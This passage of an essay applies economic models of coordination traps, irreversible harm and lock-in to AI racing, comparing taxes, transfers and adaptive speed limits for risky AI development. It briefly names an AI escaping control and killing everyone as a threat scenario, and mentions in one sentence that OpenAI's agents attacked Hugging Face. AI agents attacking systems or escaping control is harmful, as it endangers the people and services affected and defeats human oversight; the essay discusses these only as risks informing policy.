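Suppose ten firms each choose between racing and restraint. A firm that races gets 50 whatever the others do. A firm that restrains itself gets 10 for each other firm that does the same, perhaps because careful firms share safety tools. Each firm therefore gets 90 if all ten restrain themselves and 50 if all race. Both outcomes are equilibria, because a firm that switched alone would fall from 90 to 50 in the first case and from 50 to nothing in the second.

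| Other firms that restrain themselves | Restraint pays | Racing pays | Harm that racing does to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 6 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| 9 | 90 | 50 | 90 |

When everyone races, a tax equal to the current marginal harm is zero, so the race goes on. Only a tax above 50 would stop a firm that expects the others to keep racing. The government could instead fix the tax at 90, the harm one racer would do if all the others restrained themselves. A firm that raced would then get −40, so every firm would restrain itself whatever it expected the others to do. Once seven firms have switched, the government can drop the tax, because each of the seven gets 60 and the other three can get 70 by joining them.

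A tax that always matched the current harm would help a little, because it would take only four restrained firms, instead of seven, to sustain restraint and attract the rest. But no firm would want to be among the first three to switch. *How to Fix a Coordination Failure* (Sturm, 2023) describes work by William Sandholm showing that such a tax leads to the best outcome in the long run if people respond to current payoffs but occasionally act against them. With ten firms, several might have to act against their payoffs at about the same time to reach that outcome.

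If the firms switched one by one, their total payoff would fall from 500 to 410 by the third switch, return to 500 only with the sixth, and then rise to 900. Pigou knew that an economy could have several such peaks. In a passage that Sturm quotes, Pigou compares them to hills and notes that "only one of them is the highest hill-top of all". A tax set at the margin can keep an economy at whichever peak it has already reached.

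This example does not refute premise (2) of the reduction thesis. Each firm is worse off because of what the others do, as the premise requires, even though no single firm's choice makes any difference.

### The big push

Economists studied this problem long before anyone wrote about multipolar traps. Rosenstein-Rodan (1943), in *Problems of Industrialisation of Eastern and South-Eastern Europe*, imagined a shoe factory that hires 20,000 unemployed farm workers. They would spend only part of their wages on shoes, so the factory might not find enough customers. But if a million workers started at once in factories that made most of what they wanted to buy, they would be one another's customers. He proposed planning all the new industry in the region "like one huge firm or trust". As in Coase's merger, the combined firm would count the benefits each factory brought to the others as its own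 profit.

Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny turned the idea into a set of models in *Industrialization and the Big Push* (1989). In one of them, factories have to pay more than traditional workshops because people dislike factory work. Suppose each industry has 100 workers, and a workshop worker makes one unit of goods and earns 1. A factory needs 20 workers to set it up. Each of its other workers makes two units, and everyone it employs earns 1.5.

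| | One industry builds a factory | Every industry builds one |
|---|---|---|
| Units each factory sells | 100 | 160 |
| Workers it employs | 70 | 100 |
| Its wage bill | 105 | 150 |
| Its profit | −5 | 10 |

Nobody wants to build the only factory, although everyone would gain if every industry built one. As with the ten firms, a marginal subsidy for the first factory would be zero. Its workers spend their higher wages at workshops that sell at cost, so no other business profits from the extra sales.

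The effect works entirely through markets, which makes it a pecuniary externality. Such effects normally cancel out, but this one doesn't, because factories charge more than the cost of making another unit and so profit from each extra sale. Even so, it doesn't always create a second equilibrium. Murphy and colleagues show that if factories paid ordinary wages and helped one another only through their owners' spending, a factory that lost money would shrink everyone else's market, and the economy would have just one equilibrium.

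They suggest that a government could subsidize investment in enough industries to reach a critical mass, or that persuasion alone might work. They quote a historian's account of nineteenth-century American entrepreneurs who overestimated how fast the economy would grow and invested so much that it grew as fast as they had expected.

It is less clear how much countries lose in practice by settling in the wrong equilibrium. Sturm proposes a "super-Pigouvian" subsidy, which pays people for the direct benefits of their choice and for the later choices it leads others to make. In a model fitted to South Korea's drive into heavy industry in the 1970s, this subsidy improves on the worst equilibrium under ordinary Pigouvian policy by only about 2 percent of those industries' value added.

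Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, identified two features that several models of this kind share. The players' choices affect one another's payoffs, which they call a spillover. The choices are also strategic complements, meaning that each player wants to do more when the others do more. The fish farmers' lake has spillovers but no complementarity, because a farmer gains $299 by switching off a filter no matter how many others have done so. The lake therefore has only one equilibrium.

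Complementarity is necessary for several equilibria in their model, but it isn't sufficient. At some level of activity, one more unit from everyone else must make each player want to do at least one more unit. If spillovers are always positive, everyone prefers the equilibrium with the most activity, but even that equilibrium has too little activity. A group may therefore need a push to reach the best equilibrium and then an ordinary Pigouvian subsidy to improve on it. The ten firms don't need the subsidy, because restraint in that example is all or nothing.

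### Starrett's difficulty

Starrett (1972), in *Fundamental nonconvexities in the theory of externalities*, found a related problem with Arrow's idea of creating a market for every external effect. The problem arises because a victim can shut down, after which it loses nothing more. Suppose a laundry earns 60 in clean air and loses 10 for each unit of smoke, so it closes at six units. The factory next door gains 5 from each unit of smoke it emits, up to ten units.

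| Units of smoke | Laundry | Factory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 5 | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| 6 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Clean air is the best outcome. But if the factory already emits ten units and the laundry has closed, cutting one unit costs the factory 5 and helps nobody, so the marginal tax is again zero. Economists call this situation nonconvex, because a compromise between two good outcomes can be worse than either.

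A market in smoke rights also fails, because no price makes supply equal demand. At any positive price, the laundry could close and sell an unlimited number of rights. At a price of zero, it would sell none, while the factory would want ten.

Boyd and Conley (1997), in *Fundamental Nonconvexities in Arrovian Markets and a Coasian Solution*, accept that such markets fail but blame the way Starrett sets them up. A limit on the number of rights shows how much the setup matters. If the law allows only ten, a price of 5.50 works because the factory doesn't want any rights at that price, and the laundry earns more by staying open than the 55 it could get by closing and selling all ten. Murty (2010), in *Externalities and fundamental nonconvexities*, reconciles the two approaches by distinguishing harmful things that firms produce, such as pollution, from public commodities that nobody produces.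 The nonconvexity affects only the first group.

Baumol and Oates (2012), in *Detrimental externalities and nonconvexities in the production set*, show that any harmful externality can create several local optima if it is strong enough. A tax can change where an economy ends up, but not the technology that creates the separate optima, and it may steer the economy away from the best one. Starr (2010) concludes in lecture notes that a government may need direct regulation to reach an efficient outcome at one of the extremes.

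Careful AI developers could end up like the laundry. Once they have left the market, racing no longer harms them, so an official who measured the harm to the remaining competitors would find very little.

### The big push in reverse

Banerjee and Wang apply this reasoning to firms that replace workers with AI. In their model, the law offices, design studios and other service firms in one region already use AI. Each can keep a team of specialists or automate the team's work. A firm that keeps its team has a fixed payroll, while a firm that automates pays more of each dollar of sales to an AI supplier outside the region. Workers spend part of their wages locally, so each payroll adds to other firms' sales.

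Let *M* be a firm's sales and *K* the payroll of a full team. Let *b*ₕ and *b*ₐ be the shares of each dollar that remain after AI fees with a team and without one. If automation replaces the whole team, keeping it pays better when

(*b*ₕ − *b*ₐ)*M* > *K*.

Suppose a team costs 100, firms keep 70 cents of each dollar with a team and 20 cents without one, and the owners live elsewhere. Outside clients spend 160 at each firm, and workers spend 60 percent of their wages locally. Sales are then 220 per firm if every firm has a team and 160 if none does.

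| One firm's profit | Others keep teams | Others automate |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps its team** | 54 | 12 |
| **Automates** | 44 | 32 |

A team pays for itself only if at least two thirds of firms have one. There are two stable outcomes, one in which every firm keeps its team and one in which none does, and every firm earns more in the first.

Here one firm's switch still benefits the other firms at the margin, even in the bad equilibrium, but by less than the switch costs the firm. A new team's wages add 60 to local sales, and when everyone else has automated, the other firms keep 12 of that. Rebuilding a team costs the firm 20 in profit, so a payment of 12 won't persuade it.

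| Firms with teams | Profit a firm gives up by having one | What it adds to other firms' profits | Extra support needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 10% | 17 | 15 | 2 |
| 50% | 5 | 27 | 0 |
| All | −10 | 42 | 0 |

Banerjee and Wang propose a transfer between firms that needs no public money. If a share *x* of firms have teams and the government wants to make having a team more attractive by *s*, each automated firm pays *xs* and each firm with a team receives (1 − *x*)*s*. For example, when half have teams and *s* is 27, each automated firm pays 13.5 and each firm with a team receives 13.5. California and China already run similar schemes, in which carmakers that sell too few electric cars buy credits from those that sell more. In the example, the government could withdraw the extra support once about 13 percent of firms had teams, and the payments would stop when all firms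 had them.

The extra support is for firms that look only at current profits. Firms that look ahead might rebuild without it if they expect others to follow. Each firm in the model can reorganize only at random times, so it has to guess how the market will develop until its next chance. Suppose that chances come every two years on average, that firms discount the future at 10 percent a year, and that switching is free. Under Banerjee and Wang's formulas, the marginal transfer then makes recovery possible from any starting point. But if fewer than about 24 percent of firms have teams, continued automation is also possible, and the transfer leads to recovery only if firms expect one. Banerjee and Wang therefore pair the transfer with an effort to coordinate expectations. A government might announce a date for rebuilding, or start with a transfer of more than 20, which would let a firm gain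 from rebuilding even if no others followed.

The government should also be careful about repealing the rule after the payments stop. With these numbers and no transfer, even firms in a region where every firm has a team could start automating if they all expected each other to. Keeping the rule would prevent this and would cost nothing as long as nobody automated. The ten firms' tax of 90 could lapse safely only if each firm trusted the others to keep their teams.

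In *The AI Layoff Trap*, by contrast, each firm profits from automating beyond the joint optimum no matter what the others do, so the tax has to be permanent. The ten firms would be in the same position if a racing firm also gained 10 from every other firm that held back. Racing would then always earn a firm 50 more than restraint and do 90 of harm to the others. A marginal tax of 90 would stop the racing immediately, but every firm would race again as soon as the government repealed it.

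Banerjee and Wang's measure of welfare includes the region's workers and the firms' owners but not the AI supplier. In the example, automation lowers each firm's profit by 22 and raises the supplier's revenue by 62 per firm. The workers neither gain nor lose, because in this version of the model the wage only just compensates them for working. If more than about 35 percent of the supplier's extra revenue is profit, the supplier gains more from automation than the firms lose. The firms would still be in a trap by Alexander's definition, but if they escaped it, the supplier would lose more than they gained.

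### Which equilibrium will a group reach?

In a 1988 book, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten compared equilibria by how risky they are. In a symmetric game with two players and two choices, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action has the higher average payoff against an opponent equally likely to choose either action. If the other service firms were equally likely to all keep their teams or all automate, a firm would earn 33 on average by keeping its team and 38 by automating. Automation is therefore risk-dominant, although every firm earns more when they all keep their teams. When the two criteria conflict, Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to the equilibrium with the higher payoff for everyone.

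Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme gave a reason in 1993 to expect the risk-dominant outcome. In their "global game," each player has a slightly different estimate of the payoffs. Suppose each of the ten firms has its own estimate of what racing pays. A firm that estimates more than 90 will race whatever the others do. A firm that estimates 89 would restrain itself only if it were almost sure that all nine others would, but some of them have probably estimated more than 90, so it races too. The same reasoning then applies to successively lower estimates, while similar reasoning favors restraint at successively higher estimates, starting from zero. The two meet at 45. A firm with that estimate thinks the number of other firms showing restraint is equally likely to be anything from zero to nine. The average is 4.5, so it expects restraint to pay 45, the same as racing.

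Since racing pays 50, the prediction is that all ten firms will race. A tax on racing of just over 5 would reverse that prediction, whereas a firm certain that the others will race would race too unless the tax exceeded 50. The small tax would have to stay in force, though nobody would pay it. The prediction also depends on firms having mostly private information. If they all see and trust the same public forecast, both outcomes can become possible again. Public statements by the heads of AI companies might therefore matter even if they contain no promises.

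Experiments suggest that group size matters as well. John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil (1990) studied a game in which everyone's payoff depended on the lowest effort in the group. In groups of 14 to 16 people, the lowest effort soon fell to the minimum, while most pairs who kept playing together reached the maximum. This is mildly encouraging for coordination among a handful of frontier developers, although the players had much less at stake.

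Paul Krugman asked in 1991 when history decides the outcome and when expectations do. History matters more if people adjust slowly or care little about the future, because others' later choices then have little effect on the best choice today. If the service firms get no transfer and can reorganize every two years on average, expecting either outcome can bring it about whenever more than 39 percent of them have teams. If they can reorganize only every twenty years, expectations matter only between 56 and 89 percent, and the starting point decides the outcome outside that range. An AI company can move computing power between projects quickly, so expectations probably matter a good deal in an AI race, although rebuilding a safety team takes longer.

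Banerjee and Wang combine these ideas by adding random shocks to profits. If firms can reorganize very often, they end up in the risk-dominant equilibrium. Better AI can then tip a region into automation even though the better outcome is still available. In the example, if automated firms kept 15 cents of each dollar, a team would pay for itself once 36 percent of firms had one, and the firms would keep their teams. At 20 cents, the share would be 67 percent, and the firms would automate. If rebuilding teams later cost more than about 193 per team, nearly two years' payroll, a planner starting from full automation would leave the region automated.

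### The right tax for premise (3)

Premise (3) is that known remedies work on multipolar traps. These cases support it if "known remedies" means every remedy in economics. Taxes, subsidies, transfers and joint planning can move a group to a better equilibrium, and Rosenstein-Rodan recommended some of them in 1943. But the textbook rule, a tax equal to the current marginal harm, can leave the group where it is. An official who followed it might measure no marginal harm and conclude that the firms had no problem.

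The choice of remedy therefore depends on which game the parties are in. If the danger is in the range where racing and pacing are both equilibria for AI companies, a temporary penalty for racing could be enough, provided the companies trusted one another to keep pacing after it ended. If the danger is below that range, they would start racing again once the penalty ended.

The temporary penalty is also harder to calculate. For the ten firms, a tax equal to the harm one racer would do if everyone else showed restraint works exactly when universal restraint is better for them than universal racing. If a careful firm gained only 5 for each other careful firm, the tax would be 45, and a firm that expected the others to race would still race. That is the right result, because universal racing would then be better for the firms. But nobody can observe that harm while everyone is racing, so the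 government would have to estimate it for an industry that doesn't yet exist.

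## Irreversible harm and lock-in

A government that sets a tax too low can usually raise it a year later, but that won't correct the mistake if competition has already caused irreversible harm. Lock-in is a milder case, in which people can still leave a bad situation, but only with great difficulty or expense. Both make it more important to choose well the first time, and economists have worked out how much it is worth to wait before choosing.

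### The value of waiting

Suppose that an irreversible step, such as flooding a valley for a dam, will either gain 100 or lose 80, with equal probability. Taking the step now is worth 10 on average. Now suppose that a year's wait would reveal which outcome to expect. One could then go ahead only if the news was good. If a gain next year counts for 90 percent of the same gain today, waiting is worth

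0.9 × ½ × 100 = 45.

Waiting avoids an expected loss of 40 but gives up 5 by delaying a possible gain, so the option value of waiting is the difference, 35.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, introduced this idea. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages make too many irreversible decisions, even if they don't mind risk. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that the idea is formally equivalent to a concept in financial economics, the value of being able to postpone an investment.

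Waiting has this value only if the decision is uncertain and irreversible and people can learn something by waiting. If they learned nothing during the year, waiting would be worth 9 and acting now 10. If they could undo the step after a year, so that a bad outcome meant a loss of only 8, acting now would be worth 46, slightly more than waiting. Option value can also be small in practice. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which it mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world.

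### When a rival may go first

Now suppose that two companies can take the step, and only the first can win the 100. If both act now, or if both wait and the news is good, each is equally likely to be first. The loss of 80 might fall only on the company that goes first, or on both. The table gives one company's average payoff.

| | Rival waits | Rival acts, loss falls on the first mover | Rival acts, loss falls on both |
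|---|---|---|---|
| **Company waits** | 22.5 | 0 | −40 |
| **Company acts** | 10 | 5 | −15 |

This is an assurance game whether the loss falls only on the first mover or on both companies. If both act and the loss falls only on the first mover, they get 10 between them instead of 45, so competition destroys the whole option value of 35. Both are more likely to act when the loss is shared. A company then does better to wait unless it thinks its rival is more than 33 percent likely to act, compared with 71 percent when the loss falls only on the first mover.

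*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 1999) notes that a firm that invests first ignores the damage to its rival's option to wait. This is an externality, as premise (2) of the reduction thesis requires. If two identical firms compete for a winner-take-all prize, they invest as soon as it is barely profitable. But Weeds also finds that competition can lengthen the wait. If research takes an uncertain time to succeed and one firm's start would make the other start immediately, both may wait longer than a firm with no rival would.

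Tan contrasts the AI race with a nuclear standoff. In a standoff, a state that doesn't strike first can expect peace as long as its enemy fears retaliation, so more destructive weapons make it more willing to wait. In the AI race, Tan assumes that the rival will act. Waiting then offers no such protection, because a rival's failed AI would harm both sides.

### Keyboards and video recorders

People can also get stuck without any disaster. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) considers technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Suppose a new customer gets a benefit of 10 from either technology A or B, plus 3 if they choose the one they favor. They also get 1 for each existing user of A if they choose A, or 2 for each existing user of B if they choose B. Half the customers favor A and half favor B.

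If the first four customers all favor A, a 1 in 16 chance, they all choose it. The next customer then gets at least 14 from A and at most 13 from B, so everyone chooses A from then on. After a hundred customers, someone who favors B gets 110 from A, but would have got 213 from B if the others had chosen it. Arthur warns that standard taxes and subsidies may not easily reverse such an outcome. In the example, a subsidy of just over 1 could have persuaded a fifth customer who favored B to choose it, but after a hundred customers it would take more than 97.

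Railway gauge is a fairly uncontroversial case of lock-in. According to the encyclopedia article *Path Dependence*, new lines have nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they connect to, even when engineers preferred another. The most famous case is the QWERTY keyboard. In 1985, the economic historian Paul David argued that typists were stuck with a layout much worse than the later Dvorak design. Few people learned Dvorak because the machines were hard to find, and they were hard to find because so few people had learned it.

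Liebowitz and Margolis reject this account in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. They had already found the evidence for the keyboard story highly problematic. David had repeated a claim that retraining in Dvorak pays for itself within ten days. If the claim were true, an employer could profit by retraining its own typists, without waiting for anyone else. Liebowitz and Margolis also deny that VHS defeated a notably better video format, Betamax. In the numerical example, a company that owned B could pay early customers to choose it and recover the money from later ones.

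Liebowitz and Margolis argue more generally that a situation can be costly to leave without being inefficient. The path people happened to take may be as good as any other, or it may turn out worse in a way nobody could have foreseen. They see a market failure only if people knew of a better feasible alternative, then or now, and still didn't take it. For example, if switching keyboards would bring benefits of 50 and cost 60, typists should keep the old one.

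This standard is useful, but it can classify too many bad outcomes as efficient. Liebowitz and Margolis count the cost of organizing a change like any other cost. Alexander's country of electric shocks would then be efficient for as long as its citizens had no practical way to organize a revolt. The two companies, by contrast, could fail the test. They would be taking the step now knowing that waiting together would be worth more, so the loss is a market failure if they could have made an enforceable agreement.

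Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) found no empirical support for claims that private markets had locked in inferior outcomes, but added that less is known about other settings. Their finding therefore gives less reason to doubt that competing states could lock in a bad outcome than that competing video formats could.

### Harm that ends the game

Typists who regret their choice of keyboard can weigh the effort of switching against the benefit. If an AI catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation, to sue, or to learn from the mistake. A 1 percent yearly risk of a disaster that costs a year's income lowers average income by about 1 percent, whereas the same yearly risk of extinction reduces humanity's expected future to about a hundred years.

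Most economic remedies rely on trial and error, as Europe's carbon cap did. Extinction would leave no chance to try again, and nobody can estimate its probability by counting past cases.

Less extreme harms can also last a long time, for different reasons.

| Harm | Example | Can a tax collected afterward deal with it? |
|---|---|---|
| Slow recovery | An accident that closes a fishery for 20 years | Yes, if whoever caused it can pay |
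| Permanent loss with survivors | The extinction of a species | It can compensate people but not restore what they lost |
| Entrenched power | A government that uses AI to make itself impossible to remove | Only if someone can still make it pay |
| Human extinction | An AI that escapes control and kills everyone | No |

If an accident costs a fishery $10 million a year for 20 years, an upfront payment of about $136 million would cover the loss at 4 percent interest. The company that caused the accident could pay that if it had enough assets. Entrenched power can prevent victims from collecting compensation even when the money exists, because the ruler may control the courts and the tax office. Value erosion can also leave a loss uncompensated if the people who would have demanded a remedy no longer miss what they lost.

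Tan argues that liability could reduce the risk of extinction, even though no court could enforce it after an extinction. A company can't know in advance whether a failure of its AI would be survivable, so the precautions it takes to avoid paying for a smaller disaster would also make the largest one less likely. By Tan's calculation, a liability equal to the combined damage to both players would close the suicide region, but courts could collect it only after survivable disasters.

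Premise (3), that known remedies work on multipolar traps, therefore holds for extinction only if "known remedies" means those that act before the harm occurs. Taxes and limits can both do this, and economists have recently studied how to design them for technologies whose dangers are still unknown.

### How fast to adopt a dangerous technology

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some industries that have adopted it can't switch back. Society can learn about the danger just by waiting, because each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one is coming.

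The paper's main example assumes a 20 percent chance that a disaster will ever come. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. It does damage worth one to five times the output of an industry that has adopted the new technology, and half of those industries cannot switch back to the old one. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year, people discount the future at 4 percent, and the two technologies start out equally good. The table applies the paper's formulas to two growth rates for the new technology.

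| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still coming | Industries that should have adopted, at 2.6% growth | At 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

After the early years, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because its power to do damage also grows faster and because a short delay sacrifices little when benefits grow almost as fast as people discount them. This holds only if the damage is larger than the technology's benefits. If it is smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

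The slow start also depends partly on the assumption that the new technology is initially no better than the old one. If it started out 50 percent better, the formulas imply that about 12 percent of industries would adopt it immediately and all of them within about 29 years. That is still slow, but much faster than the 43 years it takes when the two start out equal and the new one improves by 2.6 percent a year.

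Left alone, firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on using the new technology can correct this before any disaster happens. Let *μ* be the chance that a disaster is still coming and *λ* the yearly rate at which it would then arrive. Let *η* be the chance that an industry can't switch back, *δ* the damage to society and *γ* the part that falls on the firm, both as multiples of the industry's output *Q*. If *ρ* is the discount rate and *g* the technology's growth rate, the right tax is

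*μλη*(*δ* − *γ*)*Q*/(*ρ* − *g*).

Suppose society would lose five times the industry's output in a disaster and the firm would lose twice its output. At 2.6 percent growth, the yearly tax starts at 107 percent of output, which amounts to a ban, and falls to 18 percent after 40 years without a disaster.

Taxes are therefore enough in this model if the government can set a different one for each industry, but a single rate may not be. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. Those companies have little to lose, so under any uniform tax they would be among the first to adopt the technology, when they should be among the last. In such cases, it is better to bar the most dangerous industries from using the technology until a set date and let the others choose.

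A government could instead announce a tax that firms would pay only after a disaster. If firms believed the announcement, they would be just as cautious. But Acemoglu and Lensman doubt that the threat would be credible, because after a disaster every firm that could switch back would already have done so, and collecting the tax would change nothing.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, also find that a Pigouvian tax doesn't achieve the best outcome if developers disagree about the danger and the regulator can't observe what they believe. They propose that the regulator decide whether a developer may release a system immediately or must test it on a limited scale first. After a test, the regulator would use the results to approve or withdraw the system.

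### A speed limit

An AI company may know much more than the government about how dangerous its work is. Suppose society would gain 10 from the next increase in a technology's scale if it is safe and lose 100 if it isn't. Society should allow the increase only if the chance of danger is below 9 percent. If the company would bear only 20 of the 100, it will go ahead whenever that chance is below 33 percent.

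A tax of 7.27 would make the company stop at 9 percent, as society would want. But the government can set the right tax only if it knows how much of the harm the company takes into account. If the company ignores all of it, it would continue under the same tax until the chance of danger reaches 27 percent. A ban on the increase would work in either case, although it would also stop a company that had good evidence of safety.

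*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) shows that, in the worst case, a tax proportional to the amount of research can result in unlimited harm. Some technologies give no warning before a disaster. While nothing goes wrong, a company developing one becomes slightly more confident and keeps going, though never confident enough to make continuing worthwhile for society. A fixed limit on the amount of research prevents this.

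*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) considers two ways a company can learn about a technology. It can expand the technology, which is risky because it can never reduce the scale again, or it can wait, which delays any benefits. The government doesn't know how the company learns or exactly how much more eager the company is than society to expand. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the policy with the best worst-case result is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may expand the technology in each period. The government adjusts the cap as it learns more.

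Below the cap, the company is free to choose. It is more willing to take risks than society is, so if it learns something that makes it want to slow down, society would want that too, and the government has no reason to interfere. Among the policies that do best in the worst case, the speed limit is also the only one the government would never later want to replace, provided the technology has a finite number of possible levels.

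Weitzman's case for caps depends on how quickly gains and damages change, while Koh and Sanguanmoo argue for caps because they protect society from a company whose knowledge and motives the government can't see.

| Assumption | Acemoglu and Lensman | Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | One representative firm in each industry | One company expanding a technology |
| How people learn | By waiting, and everyone learns the same | By waiting and by expanding, and the company may learn more |
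| What is irreversible | Some industries can't switch back after a disaster | The company can never reduce the technology's scale |
| What the government knows | The damage in each industry | Its own evidence, but not the company's evidence or exact motives |
| How to judge a policy | By its average result | By its worst-case result |
| Best policy | A separate tax for each industry | An adjustable cap on growth |

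Neither model includes a rival who might take the prize first. If two countries race, each would need a reason to keep its tax or speed limit when the other could abandon its own. The models describe what a government with authority over every developer should do, so they support premise (3) only where such a government exists.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open how high the limit should be and who should enforce it. They think, in hindsight, that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them. They wrote this in June 2026, the month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Even without that attack, a good outcome wouldn't show that the risk was worth taking, just as regretting a technology doesn't show that choosing it was a mistake.

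### The costs of delay

A delay can also do irreversible harm. Suppose more capable AI would prevent a million deaths a year. If we count only the roughly 8 billion people alive today, a one-year delay saves lives on balance only if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. Counting future generations would lower that threshold. But if the delay does not reduce that risk, a million people die for no benefit.

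The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* argues that delaying an action often reduces its benefits and sometimes means missing the best moment for it. Waiting can be better only if people expect to know more later or expect the action to become more beneficial. The OECD gives climate change as a case where both acting and waiting have irreversible effects. Governments that postpone cutting emissions avoid spending money they can't recover, but the planet warms while they wait.

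Restrictions can themselves become hard to remove. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, compares the information channels and codes that organizations depend on with long-lasting machinery. An agency that licenses AI models would train inspectors and write procedures, and licensed companies might come to rely on it to keep out competitors. The agency, its inspectors and these companies would then have reasons to keep the rules after the danger had passed.

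In the first example, where waiting is worth 45 and acting now 10, suppose that a one-year pause might turn into a permanent ban. The pause is still the better choice unless the chance of a permanent ban is above 78 percent. The risk of a ban would matter more if the gains from acting were larger or the danger smaller. Koh and Sanguanmoo call holding up progress forever "a different kind of tragedy", and in their models the government can loosen the limit as evidence of safety arrives. But if people can learn about the danger only by expanding the technology, a limit that allows no expansion also keeps them from learning that it is too strict.

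A legislature can reduce the risk of lock-in by making a restriction expire unless legislators vote to renew it. This safeguard would be harder to apply to a worldwide authority strong enough to stop every developer, because it might be able to renew its own powers indefinitely. If the single power that Alexander and Bostrom hope for turned out to have bad values, nobody outside it could correct the mistake.

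Another way to reduce both risks is to make early steps easier to undo. In a commentary on AI regulation, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) recommends looking for ways to make AI adoption more reversible. For example, a hospital that keeps its old procedures and trained staff can stop using an AI system that makes dangerous mistakes, so it can try one sooner with less risk. This works only for harms that people notice while they can still stop them.
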